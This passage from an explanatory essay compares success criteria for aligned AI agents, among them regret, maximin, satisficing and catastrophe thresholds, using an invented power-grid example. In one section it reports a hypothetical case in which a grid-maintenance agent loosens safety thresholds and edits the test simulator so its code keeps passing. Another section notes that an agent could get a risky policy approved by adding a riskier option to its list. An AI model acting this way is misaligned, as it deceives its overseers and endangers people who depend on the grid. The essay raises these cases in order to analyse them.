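# Choosing the success criterion for an aligned agent: regret, worst case or satisficing

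## What a success criterion has to settle

A success criterion for an artificial agent is a rule that classifies behavior as acceptable or unacceptable, or ranks it from better to worse. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to get AI systems to do what their designers intend, need such a rule before they can prove that an agent is safe or measure how safe it is, because the rule defines what counts as failure. Some researchers require the agent to do almost as well as the best possible agent. Others require that it never do very badly, that it reach a set level of performance, or that the chance of an irreparable disaster stay small. The same behavior can pass one of these tests and fail another.

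### The terms and the grid example

A *policy* is a rule that says what the agent does in every situation it may meet, even those that never come up. A *world* is one complete way the environment, or the correct goal, might turn out to be. The definition includes the goal because designers are often unsure what they want, at least when they have to state it exactly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, treat this as ordinary uncertainty. In their account, a designer could in principle write their preferences as a computer program, but does not know which program it would be until they have done the work.

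The *value* of a policy in a given world is how good its results are there by the designer's true preferences, averaged over chance within that world. If a policy scores 80 half the time and 60 half the time, its value is 70. The *prior* is the set of probabilities that someone assigns to the possible worlds before the agent acts. A *benchmark* is the performance that a designer compares the agent's with, and *regret* is the benchmark's value minus the agent's. Unless stated otherwise, the benchmark is the best policy for that world, which is the one someone would pick if they already knew which world was real.

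In the invented example used throughout, an agent maintains the software that runs a power grid, and a new design for that software is available. The agent can Overhaul the system by installing the new design, Tune the existing system to be more like the new design, or Leave it alone. The designers think the new design is 99% likely to be sound and 1% likely to be faulty.

| Policy | Value if the design is sound (99%) | Value if the design is faulty (1%) |
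|---|---|---|
| Overhaul | 100 | 0 |
| Tune | 70 | 30 |
| Leave alone | 40 | 40 |

A value below 10 counts as a *catastrophe*, a loss that nobody can repair.

### Four things to decide

To decide from this table whether the agent succeeds, a designer has to choose what to compare it with, which worlds to consider, how to combine the results across those worlds, over what period to count them, and where to put the cut-off.

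A success criterion first has to settle what the agent's result is compared with. If the design is sound, Tune gets 70, which is 30 less than Overhaul would have got and 30 more than the grid would have delivered with no change. The same result is therefore a shortfall or an improvement depending on the benchmark. The benchmark does not have to be the best policy. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) measures regret against a mentor, meaning a person or policy that the agent can ask what to do. The mentor may be mediocre, in which case low regret means only that the agent does about as well as a mediocre mentor. A guarantee against a demanding benchmark carries over to an easier one, but not the other way round. *Learning to Design Information* (2026), which studies how a designer can learn what to tell someone whose beliefs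 the designer does not know, uses two benchmarks, and any upper limit on regret against the harder one also limits regret against the easier one.

Choosing which worlds to list is also a judgment. The grid table has no column for a cyberattack, so no criterion applied to the table can take account of one. Once the list is fixed, the designer can average over it using the prior, look only at the worst entry, or do something in between. Averaging needs probabilities, which can be hard to obtain. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show conditions under which an agent with a slightly wrong goal can cause a catastrophe, but they give no probability for it. To get one, they would need a prior over the *proxy*, the measurable goal that an agent is given or learns in place of the designer's true preferences. An obvious candidate is a prior that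 favours simple goals, but they point out that simplicity depends on the reference machine used to write the goals as programs, and a suitable choice of machine can make any given goal as probable or improbable as one likes. Somebody would also have to defend the 1% in the grid example.

Agents usually act repeatedly, but the table gives one number per world, as though the agent acted only once. The usual standard in learning theory, which Plaut and colleagues adopt, is that average regret per step should go to zero as the number of steps T grows, which means that total regret must grow more slowly than T. Learning theorists call an algorithm with this property "no-regret". Suppose that the grid agent causes a blackout on √T of its first T days and performs perfectly on the others. It causes 100 blackouts in the first 10,000 days and 1,000 in the first million. The share of days with blackouts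 falls from 1% to 0.1% and continues toward zero, so the agent qualifies as no-regret even though it never stops causing blackouts.

The standard can also become too weak to rule out bad policies. Designers often discount, meaning they count later results for less. If each day's payoff counts for 0.9 times as much as the day before's, and no payoff is above 1, then all payoffs from now on add up to at most 10. Total regret cannot exceed 10 either, so average regret goes to zero for every policy, however bad. *Learning to Design Information* includes a warning about this. The standard is also too weak if it compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current position. An agent that has already wrecked the grid may be doing as well as anyone could from there, and Plaut and colleagues object that some published guarantees would count it as a success.

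Adding up the results of each round is the wrong way to measure success when a single failure is final. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead defines the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiplies the payoffs together. An agent that is 99.9% safe in every round has an excellent average payoff, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds is only about 37%.

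The remaining choice is the cut-off, which a designer can fix as a plain number, like the 10 in the grid example, or relative to a benchmark. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) defines a satisfactory action as the first one on the list whose average reward is within some margin ε of the best. An agent that always takes such an action can still build up large regret over time. If the best action earns 100 points a day and the agent earns 95, it is 50,000 points behind after 10,000 days, and its average regret stays at 5. It therefore fails the no-regret standard, though few people would call its behavior unsafe.

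A margin can also hide poor performance in rare cases. In the grid example, the faulty design has a weight of 1% and the values in its column run from 0 to 40, so it can move the average by at most 0.4 points. If the designers accept any policy whose average is within 1 point of the best, they in effect ignore the faulty design. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for trained agents in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They showed that a policy that pursues the wrong goal can still come within the margin when the situations that would reveal that goal are rare enough in training.

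### What the agent computes and what the designer checks

A designer can use a criterion in two ways, and conflating them causes much confusion. They can build it into the agent as an *objective*, a quantity that the agent calculates and tries to make large. Or they can keep it outside the agent as a *test* and check only whether the agent's behaviour meets it.

Moral philosophers distinguish between what makes an act right and how people should decide what to do. This distinction is the standard reply to critics of utilitarianism who complain that nobody could work out all the consequences of an act before acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains that even if good consequences are what make an act right, it does not follow that people should calculate consequences when deciding. Similarly, the measure of a good investment is its total return, but the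 best way to get a good return may be to buy an index fund and leave it alone.

A person can minimize worst-case regret without ever calculating regret. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, describes a planner who must choose between two treatments after a trial with 145 subjects on each. Picking whichever treatment had the higher success rate in the trial has the smallest worst-case regret of any rule, about 0.01 in expected success rate, compared with about 0.05 for a conventional significance test. Manski generally advises judging a decision rule by how it performs across all the states of the world that one thinks possible, whatever reasoning produced it.

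Learning agents provide another case. In Thompson sampling, an old method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, the agent keeps a set of probabilities over what the payoffs might be. Each round it draws one possibility at random according to those probabilities, takes the option that would be best if that possibility were true, and updates on the result. Regret appears nowhere in the procedure. It is the analyst's yardstick, and *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) applies it both in one fixed world and averaged over many worlds drawn from the prior. In the tutorial's three-option simulation, a greedy agent that always takes the option with the best estimate so far can get stuck on an inferior one, while the regret of Thompson sampling per round dwindles to nothing. Lu and colleagues give a bound for A options and T rounds, with payoffs between 0 and 1:

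$$\text{average total regret} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,A\,T \ln A}$$

For three options and 10,000 rounds, this comes to about 128 points out of a possible 10,000. The bound holds on average over the prior, and it applies where a bad choice loses points only in the round in which the agent makes it.

Alignment researchers worry most about the opposite failure, in which an agent does very well on its objective and badly on the test. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a hypothetical case close to the grid example. A utility company has a coding agent maintain the software for its energy grid, and rewards it for few outages and for code that passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also modifies the simulator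 so that its code keeps passing the tests. The agent now has an excellent score, but a catastrophic blackout is more likely. Because the two can diverge like this, *value* here always means value by the designer's true preferences, never the agent's own score.

A success criterion also has to specify whose uncertainty the prior represents. Many papers treat the prior as the agent's own beliefs. In their work on catastrophic performance, Marklund and colleagues argue that for questions of safety it should express the uncertainty of the designer or a third party. A prior that the designer has programmed into the agent is part of the agent, and so part of what the test is supposed to examine. Suppose the grid agent starts out certain that the new design is sound. It would calculate that Overhaul carries no risk, and a designer who used the agent's prior for the test would get the same answer.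 The 99% and 1% in the grid example are therefore the designers' probabilities.

### The main criteria written out

Decision theorists agree almost universally that an agent should not choose a policy if another does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. This rule eliminates none of the three policies in the grid example, because each beats each of the others in one column and loses to it in the other. Manski writes that there is "no clearly best way" to choose among the policies that remain.

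V(π, w) is the value of policy π in world w, P(w) is the prior probability of that world, and V\*(w) is the highest value any policy gets in it. The main criteria can be stated briefly in this notation.

- **Expected value.** Pick the policy with the highest average value, weighting each world by its probability:
 $\max_\pi \sum_w P(w)\,V(\pi,w)$
- **Maximin.** Pick the policy whose lowest value in any world is highest:
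 $\max_\pi \min_w V(\pi,w)$
- **Minimax regret.** Pick the policy whose largest regret in any world is smallest:
 $\min_\pi \max_w\,[V^*(w)-V(\pi,w)]$
- **Satisficing.** Accept any policy whose average value reaches a set level s:
 $\sum_w P(w)\,V(\pi,w) \ge s$
- **A limit on catastrophe.** Accept any policy for which the worlds with a value below c have a total probability of at most δ:
 $P\big(V(\pi,w)<c\big) \le \delta$

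All of these criteria have variants. A designer might require the level s in every world instead of on average, or might accept any policy whose regret stays below some figure instead of minimizing regret. The first three criteria are much older than AI alignment. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trace maximin to the statistician Abraham Wald and minimax regret to Leonard Savage, and they credit Laplace with the special case of expected value in which every world gets the same weight.

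Expected value, maximin and minimax regret each rank the policies. Satisficing and a limit on catastrophe only separate policies that pass from those that fail, so several may pass, or none. The five criteria give different results for the grid example, even when people agree on every number in the table.

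## Choosing what to compare the agent with

Most theoretical work on learning agents compares the agent with the best possible policy. Marklund and colleagues find this benchmark in several papers about misaligned AI, including one that calls a policy "ε-value aligned" if its value never falls more than ε short of the best. They object that a designer who knows only how far an agent fell short of the best cannot tell whether the agent helped or did harm. In the grid example, regret alone makes leaving a working grid as it was a worse failure than destroying it. Leave alone has a regret of 60 if the design is sound, because Overhaul would have scored 100. Overhaul has a regret of 40 if the design is faulty, although it destroys the grid.

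The best policy can also be out of reach, because sometimes no agent can find out in time which world is real. Vanessa Kosoy gives an example in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). In one environment, action A leads to a permanently bad state and action B to a permanently good one, while in another the effects are reversed. No agent can have low regret in both, so high regret there doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is badly designed. Kosoy suggests a more modest benchmark for such cases. The agent starts with some actions that its designers know are safe, and by using them it may learn that others are safe too. It is then compared with the best policy that uses only actions whose safety an agent could discover this way. She adds that if the range of possible worlds is rich, the agent can discover safe actions only approximately.

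### The worst possible policy

Some researchers bring in the other end of the scale as well. Normalized regret divides the agent's shortfall from the best policy by the whole distance between the best and the worst:

$$\frac{V_{\text{best}}-V_{\text{agent}}}{V_{\text{best}}-V_{\text{worst}}}$$

If the design is sound and the three policies in the table are the only ones available, Tune has a normalized regret of 30/60, or 0.5. If the agent could also sabotage the grid, with a value of −900, Tune's normalized regret would drop to 30/1000, or 0.03, although Tune does exactly what it did before. Adding a bad enough option can bring the normalized regret of any other policy close to zero.

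Marklund and colleagues have a different objection. Only an agent that knows what people want and sets out to do the opposite would get the worst possible value, whereas most alignment researchers worry about an agent that does damage as a byproduct of pursuing a mistaken goal. Marklund and colleagues compare this damage to people cutting down a rainforest, which harms the animals, but less than if people were trying to torture them.

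However, a mistaken goal can sometimes lead to the worst result. In an example from *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. People give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to making only one turn, and 0 to making both turn, which causes a crash. The agent's goal matches theirs on the first three outcomes but gives the crash a value of 1, so the agent crashes the trains. With only four outcomes, a single error can easily fall on the worst one. In a world with an enormous number of possible states, most bad states are far from the worst, so a goal that is wrong by accident would probably lead to one of these less bad states.

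### Random behavior

Reinforcement learning researchers, who train agents by rewarding them, often compare an agent with a policy that picks actions at random. In a 2015 paper on video games, Mnih and colleagues set the scale so that random play scored 0 and a human player scored 1. This works for comparing game scores, but random actions do very different amounts of damage in different settings. An agent that submits random text to a power grid's codebase will almost never get a change accepted, but one that sends random commands to live circuit breakers may black out a city. A designer who reads that an agent beat the random policy therefore learns little about its safety without also knowing how dangerous random actions are in that setting.

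In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues use a related benchmark, the best policy anyone could choose without information about the environment or the goal. They describe its performance as "useless but benign". They later define catastrophic performance by comparing the agent with having no agent at all.

### Doing nothing and having no agent

Researchers who study side effects have long compared agents with inaction. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes the usual method, in which the designer subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward. The penalty grows with the distance between the actual state of the world and the state that some default would have produced, but the default is difficult to choose.

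If the default is the state in which the agent started, the agent has an incentive to reverse changes that people make, which *Low impact agency* (2023) calls the interference problem. If the default is the world in which the agent never acted, the agent has an incentive to undo its own work. Lindner and colleagues recount an example in which an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls, then puts the vase back on the belt to bring the world closer to the default. Designers can prevent this by restarting the comparison at every step, so that the default is what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. But then an agent that opens the front door to go shopping has no incentive to close it, even if the wind will knock over a vase indoors.

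Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent driving a car on a highway does nothing, the car crashes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out that the agent is not penalized for side effects that would also have happened if it had done nothing. In the driving example, those side effects would include a crash.

The agent puts the vase back on the belt because the penalty applies to any difference from the default, good or bad. A designer who uses the default only to judge value avoids this problem, since the designer prefers a rescued vase to a broken one. The designer still has to say what the world would be like without the agent, which may differ from a world where the agent does nothing. Suppose a utility company installs the grid agent and then dismisses its engineers. If the agent does nothing, nobody maintains the grid. If the company had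 never installed the agent, the engineers would still be there. In the original grid example, Leave alone has the same results as having no agent, so the no-agent benchmark is 40 in both worlds.

This benchmark has its own flaw, which is that it can be too easy to beat. If the grid is about to collapse anyway, an agent passes by doing barely better than collapse. An agent that scores 41 also passes, even if it could safely have scored 100.

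### Baseline value and orthogonal value

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophic performance using two reference values. *Baseline value* is the value if nobody deploys the agent, averaged over the designer's prior, so an agent that scores below it has done harm. The baseline includes the progress people would make by themselves.

That is too broad to define a catastrophe, because a robot that knocks over a vase also scores below the baseline. To show how far below a score is, Marklund and colleagues add a second point called *orthogonal value*, which is the value of a course of events that has no connection with what people want. The present world does have such a connection, and it suits human preferences rather well. People have long been improving it, and they evolved to want things that the Earth already had, such as oxygen.

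To make this exact, they consider random sequences of states that are statistically independent of the designer's preferences. Many probability distributions could generate such a sequence, so they choose the simplest, the one that the shortest computer program can describe. The first reference value they tried was the performance of a maximally competent agent with a goal unrelated to human preferences. They gave it up because it depends on what such an agent would achieve in a particular environment, which is far from obvious.

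With $V^{\emptyset}$ for baseline value and $V^{\perp}$ for orthogonal value, performance V is *η-catastrophic* if

$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

where η is a number between 0 and 1. The same condition can be written as $V \le V^{\emptyset} - \eta\,(V^{\emptyset}-V^{\perp})$, which is easier to read. The difference between the two reference values is roughly what the world would lose if it stopped suiting human preferences, and η is the share of this that the agent has destroyed. At η = 0, any performance at or below the baseline meets the condition, including that of the robot with the vase. At η = 1, only performance at or below orthogonal value does. Whoever uses the definition has to choose η, and the definition makes sense only if the baseline is higher than orthogonal value.

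### A worked example in a gridworld

Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a toy world, a grid of 48 by 48 cells whose edges wrap around. The designer has one favorite cell and one hated cell, and each is equally likely to be anywhere. With d for the number of steps between two cells, the reward for being in cell s is

$$r(s)=e^{-d(s,\,\text{favorite})^2/50}-e^{-d(s,\,\text{hated})^2/50}$$

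The reward is usually close to 1 near the favorite cell, close to −1 near the hated one and close to 0 far from both. The world starts fairly near the favorite cell because of past human effort. Its starting distance from that cell is at most a random limit, which averages 9.6 steps. If nobody deploys an agent, the world has a 20% chance of staying put at each step and otherwise moves one step closer to the favorite cell. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, so the total cannot exceed 10.

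If the world stayed in its starting cell forever, the total would average about 4.1. The progress people make without the agent adds about 3.7, for a baseline value of about 7.8. Orthogonal value is exactly 0, because any given cell is as likely to be near the hated cell as near the favorite one. Each cell's average reward is therefore 0, and so is the average total of any path independent of the designer's preferences.

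At η = 0.5, the cut-off is halfway between the two values, at about 3.9. An agent that scores 6 has done harm, since the world would have reached 7.8 without it, but its performance is not 0.5-catastrophic. At η = 0.1, the cut-off rises to about 7.0, so the same score is 0.1-catastrophic.

### The Minecraft argument

Marklund and colleagues admit that nobody would think of a walk across a grid as a catastrophe, so they turn to Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. In their example, a designer has spent a long time building a city and is considering deploying an agent to help. The designer has an ideal city and a worst city in mind. For someone with a phobia of spiders, the worst city would be one where every building looks like a giant spider.

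The game world in the example has 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 cells, and each can hold any of 440 kinds of block. One simple way to generate a state is to make every possible arrangement equally likely. This takes 12 symbols in Python, not counting the code that all such programs share. The result would almost certainly be a jumble of blocks with no city in it. The designer would lose everything they had built, which most people would call a catastrophe, at least within the game. But the jumble would almost certainly contain no spider buildings either, so its value is far above the worst possible.

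Orthogonal value depends on the simplest distribution, which might not be this one. Marklund and colleagues therefore ask whether another program of 12 symbols or fewer could produce a good city. They think this is very unlikely, because the program would have to describe parks and buildings that the designer likes. Describing spider buildings in so few symbols would be just as hard. If they are right, every distribution that simple leaves the designer with neither a good city nor a city of spider buildings. They present this part of their case as an informal argument.

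### What averaging over the prior lets through

In the grid example, the baseline is 40 and Overhaul has an average value of 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99. Overhaul therefore passes under this definition at every η, even though it has a 1% chance of destroying the grid.

This would hold even if the chance of disaster were much higher. If the design had a 50% chance of being faulty, Overhaul would average 50, which is still above the baseline. Its average would fall to the baseline only at a 60% chance of a fault, and that is under the strictest setting. If orthogonal value in the grid example is 0, then η = 0.75 puts the cut-off at 10, which is also the number that marks a catastrophe in the table. Overhaul would then pass until the chance of a fault reached 90%.

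Marklund and colleagues chose to average. Their measure applies to the process of designing an agent, before anyone knows which agent or which world will result, and a designer can use it to judge whether that process is a good bet overall. It also reflects how bad a disaster would be. If a faulty overhaul had a value of −10,000 instead of 0, the average would be −1, and Overhaul would be catastrophic at every η. How a small risk is judged therefore depends on the value the designer assigns to the disaster, which may be the hardest number in the table to defend.

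A designer can instead cap the chance of disaster itself, and must then decide whether Overhaul's 1% chance is too high.

### Dependence on a programming language

What counts as the simplest distribution depends on the language in which people write the programs. Marklund and colleagues expect their argument to hold for all commonly used languages, and they have a formal result that points the same way. Let C(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces state x, and C(p) the length of the shortest program for a distribution p. The probability that p gives to x is then at most

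$$k^{-\left(C(x)\,-\,C(p)\,-\,2\log_k C(p)\,-\,c\right)}$$

where k is the number of symbols in the language and c is a constant. A simple distribution therefore cannot give much probability to a state that is complicated to describe. In a language with 100 symbols, each additional symbol that a state needs lowers the ceiling by a factor of 100.

But the language also determines which states are complicated. Marklund and colleagues concede that someone could construct a language in which the designer's ideal city has the shortest program of any state. The simplest distribution might then produce that city every time, in which case orthogonal value would be above the baseline and the definition would stop making sense. They regard such languages as pathological, and leave open whether ordinary languages work better for some deeper reason.

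Measures based on program length are often partly protected from this problem. As Kosoy notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, changing the language changes the length of the shortest program for an object by no more than a fixed amount. She contrasts this with Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which has no useful limit of this kind. Orthogonal value seems to lack one too, because it depends on which distribution comes first. If two distributions have programs of similar length, even a small change in length can reverse their order and replace one value with a completely different one.

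In the gridworld none of this affects the result, because every cell has the same average reward, so every distribution gives 0. The language makes a difference only when the prior already favors some states over others, as it surely would in any realistic case. A designer can at least fix the language before evaluating any agent and check that a few other common languages give a similar answer.

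### The Hippocratic principle

In 2021, Kosoy proposed the *Hippocratic principle*, which also compares the agent with what people would do without it. Steven Byrnes's *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* explains it in plain terms. Under this principle, an AI should not make things worse, judged by the user's own beliefs, than they would be if the user handled them alone. The benchmark is an agent that always hands the decision to the human. Kosoy's reason is that someone who has such an AI can either run it or keep thinking about better designs, and by the principle, running it is at least as good.

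Her formal version is stricter than a comparison of averages. In the notation used here, it requires

$$\sum_w P(w)\,\max\big(0,\;V(\text{user},w)-V(\pi,w)\big)\le\epsilon$$

for some small ε, whenever the user chooses to judge the outcome. The sum counts the worlds in which the AI does worse than the user and ignores those in which it does better, so a gain in one world cannot pay for a loss in another. If the user in the grid example would have left the system alone, the three policies compare as follows.

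| | Overhaul | Tune | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value | 99 | 69.6 | 40 |
| Average shortfall from the user, ignoring gains | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Largest shortfall in either world | 40 | 10 | 0 |

With ε = 0.2, Tune passes and Overhaul fails, although Overhaul has by far the highest average. The designers supply the probabilities here, as they do for any test, whereas Kosoy's own formula uses the AI's prior.

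An AI can satisfy the principle by always letting the human decide, but that would make it useless. Kosoy sketched a procedure for doing better. The AI and the user share one keyboard, and at every step the AI either acts or hands control to the user. The user regularly reports how likely they are to succeed or fail at their task without further help, and how soon. If the user accurately reports a 99% chance of not failing within the next hour, whatever they would do in that hour has at most a 1% chance of leading to failure. The AI draws five samples from its model of what the user might do and follows the one it expects to leave the user most optimistic. Even if it always picked a disastrous sample when there was one, the risk would be at most about 5%. The rest of the time, it probably does better than the user would have. If the AI can show that the gain outweighs the added risk, it acts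 for that hour and then repeats the calculation.

Because the human is the benchmark, an AI satisfies the principle even if it ruins projects as often as its user would have. Kosoy used a stricter standard in her earlier work on delegation. As MIRI's *New paper* (2019) reports, she proved a bound on regret, in environments where some mistakes are permanent, for an algorithm that occasionally hands a decision to an advisor. Byrnes explains that the proof assumes an advisor who avoids such mistakes and sometimes acts optimally. Keeping the agent close to a learned model of someone trustworthy does not reliably remove this dependence on the advisor. *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* shows that such a constraint may fail to control an advanced agent.

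Byrnes also doubts that anyone can prove a guarantee like Kosoy's for very capable AI without first dealing directly with the ways the AI might go wrong, such as developing a goal of its own during training. He finds it suspicious that the proof would hardly mention these failures. Kosoy replies that proofs in cryptography cover every possible attack without listing any, as long as their assumptions hold. Her reply explains why a proof would not need to list failures, but it leaves open whether anyone could prove the guarantee in the first place, as Byrnes doubts.

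### Never worse than no agent, in any world

A cautious designer might set ε to zero and require that the agent do no worse than no agent in every world on the list. In the grid example, this means scoring at least 40 in both columns. If the design is faulty, Overhaul gets 0 and Tune gets 30, so the rule permits only Leave alone. This would be true even if the chance of a fault were one in a million, because the rule doesn't depend on probabilities.

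*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) proves a general version of this for a decision-maker who assigns treatments using data that only narrow a treatment's effect to a range. If the decision-maker maximizes the worst-case improvement over an existing policy and can choose any policy, the best rule keeps the existing decision wherever the range includes zero. In the grid example, the improvement ranges from −40 to +60 for Overhaul and from −10 to +30 for Tune, so both ranges include zero.

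The rule even forbids gathering information if doing so lowers the score at all. Suppose a policy gives up 1 point to test the new design and installs it only if it is sound. It scores 99 if the design is sound and 39 if it is faulty. Most designers would be very happy with that, but the policy fails because 39 is less than 40. Under Kosoy's formula, its average shortfall is only 0.01, so it passes with almost any ε above zero.

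An agent can improve on the existing policy without breaking the rule if it is certain enough about some situations. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) starts from a simulator and an estimate of how wrong the simulator might be, and defines a policy as safe if it is guaranteed to do at least as well as the existing one. Earlier methods either adopted or rejected a new policy as a whole. The method in this paper uses the new policy where the improvement is large or the simulator is reliable, and the existing one everywhere else. The grid agent could install the new design at substations where engineers have already shown that it works, and leave the others as they are.

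## Choosing between expected value, worst-case value and worst-case regret

Once the designers of the grid agent have listed the possible worlds and chosen a benchmark, they have to combine each policy's results across those worlds. Expected value, maximin and minimax regret each lead to a different policy in the grid example.

| Policy | Average value | Lowest value | Regret if sound | Regret if faulty | Largest regret |
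|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhaul | 99 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Tune | 69.6 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Leave alone | 40 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The averages use the designers' probabilities, so Tune's is 0.99 × 70 + 0.01 × 30 = 69.6. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy's value, which is 100 if the design is sound and 40 if it is faulty. Expected value picks Overhaul because it has the highest average. Maximin picks Leave alone because it has the highest minimum. Minimax regret picks Tune because its maximum regret, 30 points, is the lowest.

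Only expected value uses the probabilities. It picks Overhaul if the chance of a fault is below 50%, Tune if it is between 50% and 75%, and Leave alone if it is above 75%. The other two rules give the same answer whether the chance is one in a million or 99%.

### Choosing at random

The designers can also let the agent pick a policy at random. If it picks Overhaul with probability 1/3 and Tune with probability 2/3, its regret is 2/3 × 30 = 20 if the design is sound and 1/3 × 40 + 2/3 × 10 = 20 if it is faulty. Its largest regret is therefore 20, lower than Tune's 30.

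No other mixture does better. If the two worlds get equal weight, the average regret is 20 for Overhaul, 20 for Tune and 30 for Leave alone. Every mixture of the three therefore has an average regret of at least 20, so its regret is at least 20 in at least one of the worlds. Savage (1972) checks his examples the same way in *The Foundations of Statistics*. The equal weights are the least favorable prior, the one that makes the lowest achievable average regret as high as possible. An agent that uses minimax regret in effect plans for a 50% chance of a fault, although the designers think the chance is 1%.

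Randomizing doesn't help with the other two rules. A mixture can't have a higher average than the best policy in it, and any mixture that includes Overhaul or Tune scores below 40 if the design is faulty.

The mixture can also hide a catastrophe. If the design is faulty, the mixture has an average value of 20, which is above the catastrophe line of 10, but one time in three the agent installs the design and destroys the grid.

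Minimax regret sometimes requires randomizing and still leaves a choice between rules that recommend different actions. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study a policymaker who must decide whether to adopt a policy at home using estimates of its effect in other countries. If the home country may differ enough from the most similar one, infinitely many decision rules share the smallest worst-case regret. None of them adopts the policy exactly when a weighted sum of the estimates passes a cut-off. In their example, when the estimated effect in the most similar country is 19, one of these rules gives the policy to everyone and another gives it to about 91% of people. They recommend the rule that randomizes over the narrowest range of estimates.

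### Where expected value and maximin go wrong

Expected value is only as reliable as the prior. The grid example leaves a lot of room for error, because Overhaul has the highest average until the chance of a fault reaches 50%. That room shrinks as the stakes rise. If a faulty overhaul had a value of −10,000, Tune would have a higher average than Overhaul once the chance of a fault passed 0.3%. The designers would then have to distinguish a 0.2% chance from a 0.4% chance for a design that nobody has installed before.

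Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raises a more basic doubt about expected value. An agent that maximizes it does well on average over many possible universes, but the agent acts in only one, which may not be among those it considers. Kosoy therefore wants guarantees for each universe separately. She still regards expected value as a sound foundation, mainly because so much useful theory rests on it.

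Maximin fails when one world is bad whatever the agent does. Suppose a solar storm might destroy the grid, and every policy would then score 0. Every policy's lowest value is now 0, so maximin ranks them equally. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that when both the existing policy and the new one can turn out arbitrarily badly, typically every decision rule counts as maximin. If Tune scored 1 in the storm and the others still scored 0, maximin would pick Tune because of that one point. When all the policies score 0 in the storm, their regrets there are also 0, so minimax regret picks the same policy as before. The ranking by expected value also stays the same, because the storm lowers every average by the same proportion.

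Maximin can also make evidence useless. In an example of Savage's, someone has a ladder that may be defective. They lose 1 point if they throw it away, lose 10 if they use it and it is defective, and gain 1 if they use it and it is sound. Suppose a test passes only 1% of defective ladders. If the ladder is defective, someone who relies on the test loses an average of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09 points, slightly more than the 1 point they would lose by throwing it away untested. Someone following maximin therefore throws the ladder away whatever the test shows.

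Montiel Olea and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Keeping the existing policy is a maximin choice regardless of the data if the existing policy's worst result can occur in a world where the new policy would be no better. The grid example meets this condition because Leave alone scores 40 in both worlds.

### Irrelevant options

Minimax regret has a different weakness. Adding a policy that nobody should choose can change which of the other policies has the lowest worst-case regret. Suppose the agent could also Rush, installing an untested and more ambitious version of the new design everywhere at once. This is worth 120 if the design is sound and −50 if it is faulty.

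| Policy | Value if sound | Value if faulty | Largest regret without Rush | Largest regret with Rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhaul | 100 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Tune | 70 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Leave alone | 40 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Rush | 120 | −50 | – | 90 |

Minimax regret rejects Rush, but now picks Overhaul instead of Tune. Adding Rush raises the benchmark for the sound world from 100 to 120, which increases Tune's largest regret but not Overhaul's. If the agent can randomize, its probability of choosing Overhaul rises from 1/3 to 2/3. An agent that draws up its own list of options could therefore get a risky policy approved by adding an even riskier one.

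Expected value does worse here in one respect, because it picks Rush, which averages 118.3. It still ranks the other three policies in the same order.

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret because adding an option can change which of the existing options it picks. Savage compares this to a customer who is about to buy a chicken, hears that the butcher also has geese, and asks for a duck. Savage agrees that a rule that does this can't be identifying the best option. He regards minimax regret as only a rule of thumb for cases where people's probabilities are too vague to show which option is best.

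Savage also suggests that the behavior makes more sense for a group. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might well settle on duck after learning that goose is available. In the grid example, one engineer may be sure the design is sound and another sure it is faulty. Tune is a compromise that leaves neither of them more than 30 points short of what they think possible. Once Rush is available, the first engineer thinks Tune gives up 50 points, so the compromise moves toward Overhaul. Savage points out that the rule is undemocratic, because an opinion has the same influence whether one person holds it or a hundred do.

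The problem also arises only under a specific condition, which Puppe and Schlag (2007) state in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*. A new policy can change the minimax regret ranking only if it is strictly better than all the others in some world. Adding a policy that sabotages the grid therefore doesn't change minimax regret, although it can greatly change normalized regret.

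Designers can remove the problem by fixing the benchmark in advance. If they compare every policy with 100 in the sound world and 40 in the faulty one, regardless of which other policies are available, Tune's largest shortfall is still smaller than any other policy's after Rush is added. They then need a justification for those two numbers that doesn't rely on the best policy on the list.

### How Wald and Savage defended their rules

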